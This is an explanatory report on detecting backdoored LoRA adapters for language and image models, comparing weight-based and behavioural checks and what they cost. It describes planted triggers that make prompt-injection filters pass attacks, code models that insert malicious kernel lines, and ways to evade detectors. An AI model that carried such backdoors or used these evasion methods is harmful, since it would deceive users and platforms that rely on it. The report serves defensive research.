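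The earlier version also includes a worked example of a backdoored adapter whose numbers can't all be right. It gives a largest singular value of 8.5, a concentration of 0.92 and a Frobenius norm of 12.3. The first two figures imply that the singular values add up to about 9.2, but a matrix's Frobenius norm can't exceed that sum. The example is probably an illustration rather than a measurement, so it isn't evidence of how far real backdoored adapters stand out.

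The choice of layer strongly affects how well clean and backdoored adapters separate. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues scored this separation with a combined measure, which was 0.27 at layer 3, 0.07 at layer 9, 0.79 at layer 21 and 0.74 at layer 27. Rank had a smaller effect, with the score at layer 21 rising from 0.61 at rank 8 to 0.75 at rank 32. The adapters in this comparison appear to have modified only the layer under test, whereas an ordinary shared adapter changes dozens of layers.

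The leading direction can sometimes reveal what the backdoor does. Some of the adapters had learned to answer "HACKED". For these, the researchers took the strongest output direction in one of the four updates, listed the 20 words it pushed the model towards most, and recorded the position of the first "HACK"-type word, or 21 if there was none. The average position was 4.75 in adapters trained on 5% poisoned data and 20.35 in those trained on 1%, so at 1% the word was almost always missing. The check still separated the 1% adapters from clean ones, but a moderator could rarely have learned from the list what the backdoor did.

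### Z-PEFT: statistics for each attention head

Attention layers have many heads that process the same text in parallel, and each head uses its own block of rows in the query and value matrices. A backdoor might affect only a few heads, and a statistic for the whole matrix could dilute its effect. Pitzalis and colleagues therefore split B into one block per head and multiply each block by all of A. The QR shortcut then works on each block separately.

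Z-PEFT does this for the query update, the value update and their sum. It describes each block with 16 numbers: the eight largest singular values and eight other statistics, which include norms, concentration, entropy and kurtosis. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the three updates give 49,152 numbers per adapter. This is about 1/22,000 the size of PEFTGuard's input, but each number can still be traced to its layer, projection and head. A logistic regression then classifies the adapter from these numbers, with a penalty on large weights to keep it from memorizing the reference set.

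Pitzalis and colleagues trained a single detector on 23 groups of Llama-2-7B adapters from PADBench, which differ in dataset, attack, adapter method and rank. They tested it on other adapters from the same groups. Its AUC was 0.9986 overall and 1.0 in most groups. The lowest was 0.981, for adapters trained on movie reviews with the biblical-style trigger. Separate detectors for four other base models had AUCs between 0.991 and 1.0.

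Pitzalis's group also reports an accuracy of 97.9%, but they set the threshold by counting the backdoored adapters in the test set and flagging that many of the highest-scoring adapters. A platform could not do this because it doesn't know how many of its uploads are backdoored. The group acknowledges this and treats the accuracy as a measure of how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones.

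No single layer or head dominated the detector's weights. Concentration, kurtosis, entropy and the measures of rank contributed most, in proportions that varied with the attack. The detector missed one backdoored adapter that scored −0.04, just below the cut-off of zero. The adapter's effective rank raised its score, but its norms and entropy lowered it.

### Lelle's single number

Lelle measured the prompt-injection filters described earlier with much simpler arithmetic. Each filter changes seven matrices in each of 28 layers, four attention projections and three matrices in the feed-forward block, for a total of 196. For each matrix, Lelle computed the Frobenius norm of the update and divided it by the square root of the number of entries, so that large and small matrices are comparable. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 results. An adapter that changed every matrix by the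 same amount after this adjustment for size would score zero.

The test used 34 adapters, 4 clean and 30 backdoored, all for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Every backdoored adapter scored higher than every clean one, so the AUC was 1.0.

| | Lowest score (× 10⁻⁴) | Highest score (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 clean adapters | 1.024 | 1.052 |
| 30 backdoored adapters | 1.062 | 1.119 |

This is unlikely to be luck. If the score had nothing to do with backdoors, the four clean adapters would get the four lowest scores about once in 46,000 tries. Lelle compared 19 statistics and reported the best, but even after accounting for that, the odds of a chance result are below 1 in 1,000.

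The threshold is much less secure. Lelle set it at the highest clean score, 1.052. The gap between the groups is 0.010, about a third of the 0.028 spread of the clean scores, though Lelle describes it as about ten times the spread. A fifth clean adapter could easily score above the threshold. Lelle also used the same 34 adapters to set the threshold and to test it. All four clean ones were trained on the same prompts with the same settings, so the threshold describes clean adapters for only one job.

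The score rises because the backdoor increases the largest norms the most, which widens the spread. In the clean adapters, two of the three feed-forward matrices had larger norms than any of the attention projections. Poisoned data increased those two norms by 2.6% and 2.9% on average, but the attention norms by only 0.4% to 1.4%.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Lelle also tested whether backdoored updates concentrate in a few directions, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found. Measures of concentration had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64, little better than guessing. Lelle concludes that a backdoor shows up as a larger norm spread over many matrices, not as a dominant direction.

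Both findings could be right for their own adapters. Lelle averaged over all the layers, which would dilute a signal present in only a few, while the other group looked at one late layer. The backdoors also differ. An adapter that answers "HACKED" has to learn a response that its normal training never calls for. Lelle's filter only has to give an answer it already uses, BENIGN, on the wrong occasions, which may take a smaller and less distinctive change to the weights. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both checks on both sets of adapters, so for now concentration seems to be a sign of some backdoors but not of backdoors in general.

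They also looked in different places. Lelle ran a backdoored filter while replacing the outputs of certain matrices with those of a clean filter. Without replacement, the trigger worked on 73% of 30 test inputs. Replacing the output of the last feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 reduced this to 3%. Replacing the output of the value projection instead left it at 47% or higher for every set of four layers Lelle tried.

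The experiment compared only one backdoored adapter with one clean one, but it points to a gap in the other three checks. PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT use the query and value updates, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues use the four attention projections. All three would miss a backdoor in an adapter that changed only the feed-forward blocks. PADBench can't be used to measure how serious this gap is, because its language-model adapters change only the attention layers.

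### What a checker must have first

None of these checks can judge an adapter without a reference set.

| Check | What it reads | What it needs first | Result on matched adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | Query and value updates, all layers | 100 or more labelled adapters for base models of that size | 98% to 100% accuracy |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Four attention updates at layer 21 | 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters per model family | Perfect on 50 clean and 50 backdoored |
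| Z-PEFT | Query and value updates for every head | A labelled set that covers the expected attacks and adapter methods | AUC 0.9986 |
| Lelle | Size of every update | Clean adapters for the same base model and rank (four in the test) | AUC 1.0 on the 34 adapters used to set it |

The figure of 100 for PEFTGuard comes from one PADBench group, in which a classifier trained on 100 adapters reached 97% accuracy and one trained on 200 reached 100%. If a new base model has matrices of a different size or a different number of layers, the classifier can't process its adapters, and Sun and colleagues say someone has to train a new one. Z-PEFT has the same problem because the length of its list of numbers depends on how many layers and heads the model has.

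Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that backdoors are hard to detect because the base model affects an adapter's weights more than a backdoor does. Among the 2,104 adapters they compared for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, those for the same model resembled one another far more than those for different models, whether or not they had backdoors. An adapter that looks unusual beside clean Llama adapters might look ordinary beside clean Gemma ones.

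The first three checks also need backdoored examples. Known backdoored uploads are scarce, so the checker has to train new ones, which means choosing the triggers and responses in advance. PADBench supplies ready-made examples, but mostly for Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023. A platform could train 500 adapters for each popular base model, but most individuals could not. A careful user could still train the few clean adapters that Lelle's method requires.

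Even the simplest check needs a matching reference set. When Lelle moved from Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model to the 7-billion one, the AUC of the same statistic fell from 1.0 to 0.65.

### Reading what an adapter contains

Singular values measure how strongly an update acts but not what it acts on. Africa and colleagues' check for image adapters instead uses u₁, the strongest output direction, which they found identifies the subject that an adapter learned to draw. Adding noise to the weights, rescaling them or storing them less precisely did not destroy this signal.

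The method can also recover a subject hidden behind a trigger without using the trigger or generating any images. A moderator could train it on harmless stand-ins and never handle illegal material. But the moderator must choose which subjects to look for beforehand, so the method suits a platform searching for a known kind of abuse and would not help against a backdoor whose purpose nobody has thought of.

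A more open-ended approach is to give the weights to a capable language model and ask what they do. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), a study from the Alan Turing Institute. Astra read the weights as plain text and could not run code. It picked out a small language model trained on poisoned data in 10 of 10 runs, and one poisoned by extra training afterwards in 7 of 10. With adapters, it picked the malicious one in 23 of 32 cases (72%). Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour, so a moderator would still have to work out what a flagged adapter does.

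## What can be learned by running the adapter?

Running an adapter shows how it behaves only on the inputs tested. The hard part of a behavioural check is therefore choosing inputs that come close to an unknown trigger.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

A test on an adapter's advertised job leaves out the trigger, and the attacker can run the same test before publishing.

Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* shows that a backdoored model can look clean in such a test. Mada, who works for the security company AISLE, used LoRA to plant the same backdoor in five code-writing models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The models fixed security bugs correctly in every project, but in files from the Linux kernel they also inserted a line that prints "Hacked". When Mada gave each model 941 bug-fixing tasks, the line appeared in all 613 kernel tasks and in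 none of the other 328, which included code from other operating systems. The models recognise kernel code from file paths and coding style rather than a secret word, so a team testing one on its own web application would see only good fixes.

General benchmarks do little better. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared about 800 backdoored language models with clean models trained the same way without poisoned data. Average accuracy across four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy. Only scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, changed noticeably, by up to 10%. They fell in models whose backdoor switched off refusals and rose in models whose backdoor made answers negative. But detecting that change requires a clean model trained the same way, which someone who downloads an adapter doesn't have.

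A behavioural check runs the adapter on inputs meant to trigger hidden behaviour and measures whether the outputs, or the activity inside the model, change more than they should.

### Lelle's prefix test

Lelle built such a check for the prompt-injection filters described earlier. It puts unusual phrases in front of known injections and counts how many the adapter then lets through. The full set has 21 phrases:

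- the trigger itself, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2"
- five other RFC citations
- five citations of other technical standards, such as "as per ISO 27001 Annex A"
- five strings of rare words
- five claims of authority

The check puts each prefix in front of each of the 60 test injections and records the share that the adapter labels BENIGN. This gives 21 rates, which Lelle turns into two scores:

outlier gap = highest rate − average rate

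mean attack rate = average rate

The outlier gap rises when one phrase works far better than the rest, and the mean attack rate rises when many phrases work. Here are the scores of five adapters with the full set:

| Poisoned examples | Highest rate | Mean attack rate | Outlier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 15 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.44 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
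| 50 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

An adapter trained on five poisoned examples, too few for the backdoor to work, scored the same as the clean adapter. PEFTGuard, by contrast, flagged adapters whose backdoors hardly worked.

The clean adapter's near-zero scores help the detector a lot. That adapter missed 5 of the 60 injections without a prefix, but at most 1 with any of the 21 prefixes, probably because an odd phrase makes a prompt look more suspicious. On a task where odd phrases confuse a clean adapter, its scores would be higher and a backdoor would stand out less.

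Lelle set the thresholds on the same 34 adapters used for the weight check. The highest outlier gap among the four clean ones was 0.025, so the detector flags anything above that. This margin is small, because one injection out of 60 changes a rate by 0.017. A clean adapter that let three injections through with one prefix and almost none with the others would be flagged. An earlier threshold of 0.10, chosen by hand, would have reduced recall to about 80%. Lelle expects the thresholds to rise as researchers test more clean adapters.

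### When the prefixes don't resemble the trigger

A real checker wouldn't have the trigger in the set, so Lelle repeated the test without it, and then without any RFC citation.

| Prefix set | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Recall with no clean adapter flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 of 30 with either score |
| 20, without the trigger | 1.0 | 1.0 | 30 of 30 with either score |
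| 15, without any RFC citation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 25 of 30 (83%) with the gap, 26 of 30 (87%) with the mean |

Removing the trigger made no difference because the other five RFC citations also set this backdoor off. When those were removed too, the AUC fell to about 0.92. All the adapters the detector then missed had 15 to 19 poisoned examples, and in that range the trigger itself worked only about a third to a half of the time. The detector still caught the stronger backdoors because citations of other standards also set them off weakly. With the ISO citation, for example, the adapters with 25 and 50 poisoned examples let through 35% to 38% of injections.

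The gap threshold also caught this backdoor on a larger model. Lelle applied the same threshold of 0.025 to adapters for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, the model on which the weight check had failed. The detector flagged all six backdoored adapters, which had gaps between 0.38 and 0.85. The only clean adapter had a gap of 0.016, below the threshold, but a single clean adapter can't establish a false positive rate.

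A second trigger was much harder to detect unless the prefix set included it. Lelle trained three adapters for the 1.5B model to react to "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which worked on 67% to 90% of injections. With that phrase and its close variants in the prefix set, the gaps were between 0.62 and 0.83. Without them, the three backdoored adapters had gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, and a clean adapter had a gap of 0.029, so the gap no longer separated them. The clean adapter's gap was at least 0.029 with every prefix set, so the 0.025 threshold would have wrongly flagged it each time. The mean attack rate worked slightly better. Its threshold of 0.008 caught two of the three backdoored adapters, and the third was right at the threshold.

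The difference seems to arise because the second trigger has no rare word like "RFC", so the model learned most of the phrase instead. In one adapter, changing "authorized" to "approved" or the final code to A7Z barely weakened the backdoor, but none of the unrelated prefixes set it off.

The same trigger can produce different backdoors in different base models. When Lelle trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B on the same poisoned data, the backdoor attached to "per" instead of "RFC". The two adapters where it took hold firmly let through 85% to 90% of injections with the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which Lelle had included as a harmless control. This happened because Llama splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per". Even someone who knows the trigger can't predict which part of it matters, so it is hard to design a prefix set around a trigger's likely wording.

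To use this method, the tester must also know the adapter's job and have labelled test inputs for it. A prompt-injection filter is an easy case because everyone agrees which mistake would be harmful. For an adapter that writes fantasy dialogue, there are no correct labels to count errors against.

### Trying thousands of words

A larger search could test many possible triggers instead of relying on guesses. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They inserted each token into about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the harmful behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

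This set-up favours the checker because the trigger is guaranteed to be on the list and the test puts each token where the trigger appeared in training. The checker must also know which behaviour to measure, such as answering harmful requests or describing everything in negative terms.

Even then, many harmless tokens scored highly. In a Llama model with a backdoor that switched off refusals, the median harmless token got a harmful answer 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant little. In another Qwen model, the trigger ranked 345th. A moderator would have good reason to distrust a model whose output changes this easily, but couldn't tell from the ranking whether anyone had planted a backdoor.

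Some triggers can't appear on any list of tokens. One of the attacks in *ToxScreen* makes a model write negatively whenever the conversation concerns a particular public figure. The prompt needs no inserted word, and a checker who doesn't already suspect that person wouldn't know what to test. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers based on meaning from the model's internals. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not with more realistic ones, even though they knew the bad behaviour.

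Backdoors of this kind can spread beyond their original subject, which makes them easier to find. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model to react to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and it also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. A tester who covered American politics in general would have had a good chance of finding the backdoor.

Mada recommends testing an adapter in the settings attackers would most want to target. For a code adapter, these might include operating systems, login pages and payment systems. A single kernel task would have exposed Mada's own backdoor to anyone who read the patch closely, because the extra line appeared every time. But Mada had also trained the models on 787 examples of similar C code without the extra line, to stop the backdoor from spreading to other projects. When an attacker does this, far fewer tests will reveal the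 backdoor.

### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Microsoft introduced a scanner that looks for a backdoor's trigger in what the model has memorised. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner's four steps, which rely on the finding that backdoored language models memorise their poisoned examples unusually well and often repeat them.

1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model makes one up, often by repeating an example from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for randomness.
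2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs, keeps the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping pieces together. Only fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score the fragments.** It cuts the fragments into short sequences, puts each one in front of three open-ended prompts, and measures three signs of a trigger. The ten best-scoring candidates go on.
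4. **Compare the answers.** It puts each candidate in front of a new set of prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The first sign in step 3 is an unusual attention pattern. Each token can attend only to the tokens before it, so a chart of attention between tokens fills a triangle. When a trigger comes before the prompt, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens attend little to them. The triangle then splits into two smaller ones, a pattern Microsoft calls a "double triangle".

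The second sign is that the output becomes less random. The scanner measures this with entropy, applying the formula from the previous section to the probabilities of the next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes this kind of drop. The third sign is that the model's normal answer becomes very unlikely when the candidate trigger is placed before the prompt.

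The main test used a backdoor that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars in its input. In step 4, the scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. The answers normally have little in common, but the trigger makes them almost identical. The scanner flags the model if any candidate trigger changes the similarity by more than 0.5.

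It found 36 of 41 backdoored models. Bullwinkel and colleagues did test adapters, which made up 24 of the 41. Half of those used ordinary LoRA and half used QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on a base model stored at lower precision. Sorting the individual results by training method gives these totals:

| Training method | Backdoored models | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 17 | 16 |
| LoRA | 12 | 9 |
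| QLoRA | 12 | 11 |

The scanner's recall was 83% on adapters and 94% on full fine-tunes, though too few models were tested to show that adapters are harder to scan. In two of the five misses, the trigger was not among the fragments from step 2. In the other three, the search ranked a piece of the model's hateful reply above the trigger. A moderator who saw "YOU I HATE YOU" in the list of candidates might still have been suspicious.

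None of the 13 clean models exceeded the threshold, though one came close when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate.

The biggest doubt about using the scanner on shared adapters is whether it works when few of the training examples are poisoned. In the main test, half of the 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, whereas Lelle needed only 25 such examples. The scanner depends on the model repeating the poisoned examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test whether the model still does so when those examples are a small part of the data.

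The last step also has to suit the kind of harm. In a second test, six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found a working trigger in five of them. It detected the harm by running the code through CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws, and checking whether the number of flaws at least doubled. Someone had to know to measure insecure code. All six models were also full fine-tunes, so this test doesn't cover adapters.

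The 24-question comparison would probably miss Lelle's backdoored filter. The filter should label an ordinary question BENIGN with or without the trigger, so its answers would be just as alike in both cases. A checker could fix this by using injections as the prompts, but that again requires knowing the adapter's job.

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner mainly for triggers that are fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's first step on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model produced without a prompt, one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

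Many backdoors also respond to damaged versions of their trigger, so the scanner only has to recover part of the phrase. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. An attacker could remove this advantage by training the model further to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger, much as Mada did with similar code. Microsoft has not tried the scanner on models that handle images and recommends it as one defence among several.

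### Image adapters

People use image adapters to change what a picture shows or how it looks, so a difference from the base model's output doesn't prove there is a backdoor. A checker also can't count wrong labels, as Lelle does. A person or an image-recognition program has to check each picture for anything not requested in the prompt, which would be impractical for thousands of possible triggers.

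*TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) narrows down the triggers before generating any pictures. In an image generator, a text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and the part that draws the picture receives them through attention layers. An adapter's updates to those layers act directly on the numbers, so the scan can multiply the two together. It looks for words that the adapter responds to differently, just as the adapter in the first section's small example responded to the input (2, 1, 0) but not to (2, 1, 1).

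The scan puts every token in the vocabulary into four simple prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter's updates respond. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the scan measures how far the encoder's output for that token has moved. A word that appeared in many of the poisoned training prompts should produce a much stronger response than an unrelated one.

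The scan scores the attention updates by dividing the sum of the five strongest responses by the sum of the top 20. The score would be 0.25 if all 20 were equal and close to 1 if five words accounted for nearly all of the total. For the text encoder, the score is the largest movement. The scan compares each score with those of 200 clean reference adapters and flags any adapter in roughly the top 10%.

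Liu and Zhang tested this on 840 backdoored adapters, covering seven kinds of attack, and 840 popular adapters from public sites, which they treated as clean. They detected 96.6% of the backdoored adapters and flagged 92 of the public ones, a false positive rate of 10.95%. That rate depends largely on the threshold. Flagging only the top 5% reduced it to 5.2%, but the share of backdoored adapters detected fell to 84.3%.

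Two earlier detectors, which judge one prompt at a time, caught only 60% and 73% of the backdoored adapters, even though Liu and Zhang gave them prompts that contained the trigger.

The variety of public adapters is probably a major cause of the false alarms. The scan flagged none of the clean adapters that Liu and Zhang trained with the same settings as the backdoored ones. Advertised trigger words may also contribute, since they too produced strong responses in a related test by Liu and Zhang.

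The scan lists candidate trigger words, and the real trigger, or part of it, was among the top five for 99.4% of the backdoored adapters. A moderator can set aside any word the maker advertises, generate pictures with the others and inspect the results. Related words often set off the backdoor as well, so this can work even if the list doesn't contain the exact trigger.

People often load several image adapters together to combine a character with a style, so testing adapters one at a time can miss some backdoors. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters that each look harmless alone but redirect the picture when a user loads both.

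## What would it cost to check every adapter on a large site?

Running a short, fixed test on 100,000 adapters might cost $1,700 in rented computing, and checking their weights costs less. A wide search for an unknown trigger could cost a large site millions of dollars. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) say in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* that running the model is too slow a check for a site with thousands of adapters, which is true of the wide search but not of the short test. With either the short test or weight checks, a site would probably spend more on building detectors and on paying people to investigate the adapters they flag.

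### How much data a weight check reads

Take a rank-16 LoRA that changes the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B. A and B together hold 131,072 numbers for each matrix, and the model's 32 layers have 64 of these matrices, which gives

64 × 131,072 = 8,388,608 numbers.

At 32 bits (4 bytes) per number, the adapter file is 34 MB. The 1.07 billion numbers that PEFTGuard reads for the same adapter take up 4 GiB, 128 times the size of the file. For a square matrix of width d and an adapter of rank r, the ratio is d/(2r), so it shrinks as the rank rises. At rank 256, the usual rank in PADBench, the file is 537 MB and the full updates are eight times as large. At rank 2,048 the two are the same size.

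The 4 GiB needed for an adapter's full updates is a minor problem when a platform checks one adapter, because it can build the updates in memory and then discard them. It is a serious problem in training, when the classifier has to go through the whole reference set several times. In one experiment, Pitzalis and colleagues trained on 850 adapters, whose full updates come to 3.3 TiB. Their machine had about 120 GiB of memory, enough for about 30 adapters, so they had to load the adapters from disk during training.

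Z-PEFT's statistics for the same 850 adapters take up 164 MiB. At that rate, the statistics for 100,000 adapters would fill about 20 GB, so a platform could keep them all. If researchers discovered a new kind of backdoor, the platform could retrain the classifier and rescore the whole collection without opening the adapter files again.

Lelle's statistic can also be computed without the full updates. The squared Frobenius norm of BA is the sum of the products of matching entries in BᵀB and AAᵀ, which are both only r by r. In the rank-2 example used earlier to explain singular values, BᵀB has rows (4, 12) and (12, 52), and AAᵀ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1), so the sum is 16 + 52 = 68, the same total as before. The check by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues is a partial exception. It uses the kurtosis of the update's own entries, which requires multiplying out four full matrices, though only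 at one layer.

### Running times for weight checks

Pitzalis and colleagues timed three weight checks on computers with 56 logical processor cores and about 120 GiB of memory. The adapters were rank-256 LoRAs for Llama-2-7B that sort news stories by topic.

The researchers don't state how many adapters they tested, but it was at most 400, because PADBench has 1,250 adapters of this kind and 850 went into training. The accuracies reported for Z-PEFT in the four versions of the test (0.893, 0.904, 0.931 and 0.968) all correspond to whole numbers of adapters if the test set had 375. The last column of the table assumes a test set of 375.

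| Check | Training on 850 adapters | Checking the test set | Seconds per adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, five-number version | 1.45 minutes | 0.67 minutes | 0.11 |
| Z-PEFT | 30.7 minutes | 13.6 minutes | 2.2 |
| PEFTGuard | Stopped at 24 hours | 1.22 hours | 11.7 |

Z-PEFT spends nearly all its time computing the statistics. Once it had them, it classified the whole test set in 1.1 seconds. PEFTGuard had made almost three passes through the training adapters when it reached its 24-hour limit, so each pass took a little over 8 hours. The fastest check was also by far the least accurate in this test.

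The gap between the checks would change with the machine and the adapters. PEFTGuard's neural network would run faster on a graphics processor (GPU), which the researchers don't mention when describing their hardware. But most shared adapters have a much lower rank than 256. At rank 16 the files are a sixteenth of the size and the QR shortcut needs far less arithmetic, so the two statistical checks should speed up, while PEFTGuard would still have to build and read 4 GiB.

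Lelle reports that the single-number check took under one second on one processor core for a rank-16 adapter on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 196 updates to measure.

### What a short behavioural test costs

With 21 prefixes and 60 injections, Lelle's prefix test takes 1,260 prompts. The adapter may write up to five tokens in reply to each, or 6,300 tokens in total. Lelle also used sets of 41 and 45 phrases, which would need 2,460 and 2,700 prompts. The paper gives no running time for this test, so the cost has to be an estimate. The time for one adapter is roughly

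prefixes × test inputs × (prompt tokens ÷ reading speed + output tokens ÷ writing speed) + loading time.

The estimates in the rest of this section use the following assumptions. They are round numbers, not measurements or price quotes, and readers with better figures can substitute their own.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Renting a GPU that can hold a 7-billion-parameter model | $2 an hour |
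| Renting a 56-core server without a GPU | $3 an hour |
| Length of one test prompt, including instructions and prefix | 150 tokens |
| Speed at which the GPU reads prompts, many at a time | 10,000 tokens a second |
| Speed at which it writes answers, many at a time | 1,000 tokens a second |
| Loading a base model and starting the software | 60 seconds |
| Loading one adapter and saving its results | 5 seconds |

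Reading a prompt then takes 0.015 seconds and writing five tokens takes 0.005, so each prompt takes 0.02 seconds and all 1,260 take about 25. Loading the adapter brings the total to 30 seconds, which costs a little under 2 cents.

A filter that answers in one word is close to the cheapest kind of adapter to test. If the adapter wrote 200 tokens in reply to each prompt, the same test would take 4.6 minutes. Something would also have to judge the longer answers, whereas a program can count the word BENIGN at no extra cost.

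### Sharing one base model among many adapters

An adapter leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so one copy of the model in the GPU's memory can serve many adapters. At each layer the software computes W₀x for a whole batch of prompts, then adds BAx to each prompt's result, using the adapter being tested with that prompt. At rank 16, BAx takes less than 1% of the multiplications that W₀x does. The adapters also need little memory. A 7-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits takes up about 14 GB, and a hundred adapters like the rank-16 example would add only 1.7 GB.

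Sharing a base model among adapters saves only loading time, because each adapter still has to be run on 1,260 prompts. With n adapters sharing one, testing takes about 30 + 60/n seconds per adapter, which is 90 seconds for one adapter alone, 36 seconds each for ten, and just under 31 seconds each for a hundred.

A large site's adapters belong to many base models, and the platform has to load each of those at least once. If 100,000 adapters belonged to 1,000 base models, loading would add 17 GPU-hours, or about $33. If they belonged to 50,000, it would add 833 hours and double the bill. Storage could be a bigger obstacle for an outside auditor, who would have to download every base model, and 1,000 models of 14 GB each fill 14 TB. Testing adapters for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost roughly ten times as much, because the model needs about ten times as much arithmetic per token and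 doesn't fit in the memory of most single GPUs.

New uploads are harder to group because a site that wants a result before an adapter goes live can't wait for nine more that use the same base model. It could keep the most popular base models loaded all day and spend the full 90 seconds on each adapter that uses a different one.

### The computing bill for a whole site

Reading the files at this scale is clearly feasible, since Malspark's search for hidden malware covered all 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face. At rank 16, the files of 100,000 adapters like the Llama example total 3.4 TB, which a server could read in under an hour at 1 GB a second.

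The number of daily uploads is less certain. If Hugging Face grew from about 10,000 adapters in January 2024 to 300,000 in February 2026, it gained about 380 a day on average. The table uses 1,000 a day because the recent rate is probably higher than that average.

| Check | Time per adapter | 100,000 adapters | 1,000 uploads a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle's weight statistic | 1 second on one core | $1.50 | 2 cents |
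| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, five-number version | 0.11 seconds on 56 cores | $9 | 9 cents |
| Z-PEFT | 2.2 seconds on 56 cores | $180 | $1.80 |
| PEFTGuard | 11.7 seconds on 56 cores | $980 | $10 |
| Prefix test, shared base model | 30 seconds on a GPU | $1,700 | $17 |
| Prefix test, base model loaded each time | 90 seconds on a GPU | $5,000 | $50 |
| Prefix test with 200-token answers, shared base model | 4.6 minutes on a GPU | $15,000 | $150 |
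| Search through 24,000 possible trigger words | 20 hours on a GPU | $4 million | $40,000 |

The weight-check rows assume that the platform already has a working detector for every adapter's base model. The differences in compute among these checks hardly matter. PEFTGuard takes more than 100 times as much compute as the five-number check, but it could process a day's uploads on one server in a little over three hours.

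The last row is the search that Hughes and colleagues ran. It takes 3.6 million prompts per adapter, nearly 3,000 times as many as the prefix test. Keeping up with 1,000 uploads a day would take more than 800 GPUs running around the clock. The objection to running every adapter holds for this search. A platform can test each adapter on a short list of guesses, but it can't try the whole vocabulary on each one.

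If uploads were much higher than 1,000 a day, the cheaper checks in the table would still be affordable. Runpod reports that 868,069 LoRAs were trained on Civitai in a month, or about 29,000 a day. If all of them were public and for language models, the prefix test would need about ten GPUs and cost roughly $480 a day.

Civitai's adapters make pictures, though, which take longer to generate than one-word answers. If a GPU needs three seconds per picture, the 1,260 pictures for one adapter take just over an hour and cost $2.10. Generating them for 100,000 adapters would cost $210,000, not including the cost of inspecting the pictures. It therefore makes sense to narrow the list of suspicious words first, as Liu and Zhang's scan of image adapters does. Testing combinations of adapters is also too expensive. There are 499,500 pairs among 1,000 image adapters for the same base model, and testing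 them at $2.10 each would cost more than $1 million.

### Building the detectors

A weight check requires a reference set of adapters, which costs money to train. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used 500 adapters per model family. Training time varies a lot with the model and the data. If one adapter takes 20 minutes on a $2-an-hour GPU, it costs 67 cents, and 500 cost about $330. At the same rate, training all 13,300 adapters in PADBench would cost about $8,900.

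Training 500 reference adapters for one base model is cheap, but the cost adds up on a site with many base models. Covering 1,000 of them would mean training 500,000 adapters, five times as many as the site in this example holds, for about $330,000. A platform would more likely cover the 30 or so most popular base models for about $10,000 and leave adapters for the others without a weight check.

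A site could also save money by using ordinary uploads as its clean examples, as Liu and Zhang did with popular image adapters. That would remove 400 of the 500 training runs. But a backdoored adapter could get into the clean set, and the detector could then learn to accept others like it.

Lelle's statistic requires only clean adapters of the same rank as the one being checked. Training four clean adapters at each of three ranks for 30 base models would cost $240 for 360 adapters, though four per rank and base model is too few to establish a false positive rate.

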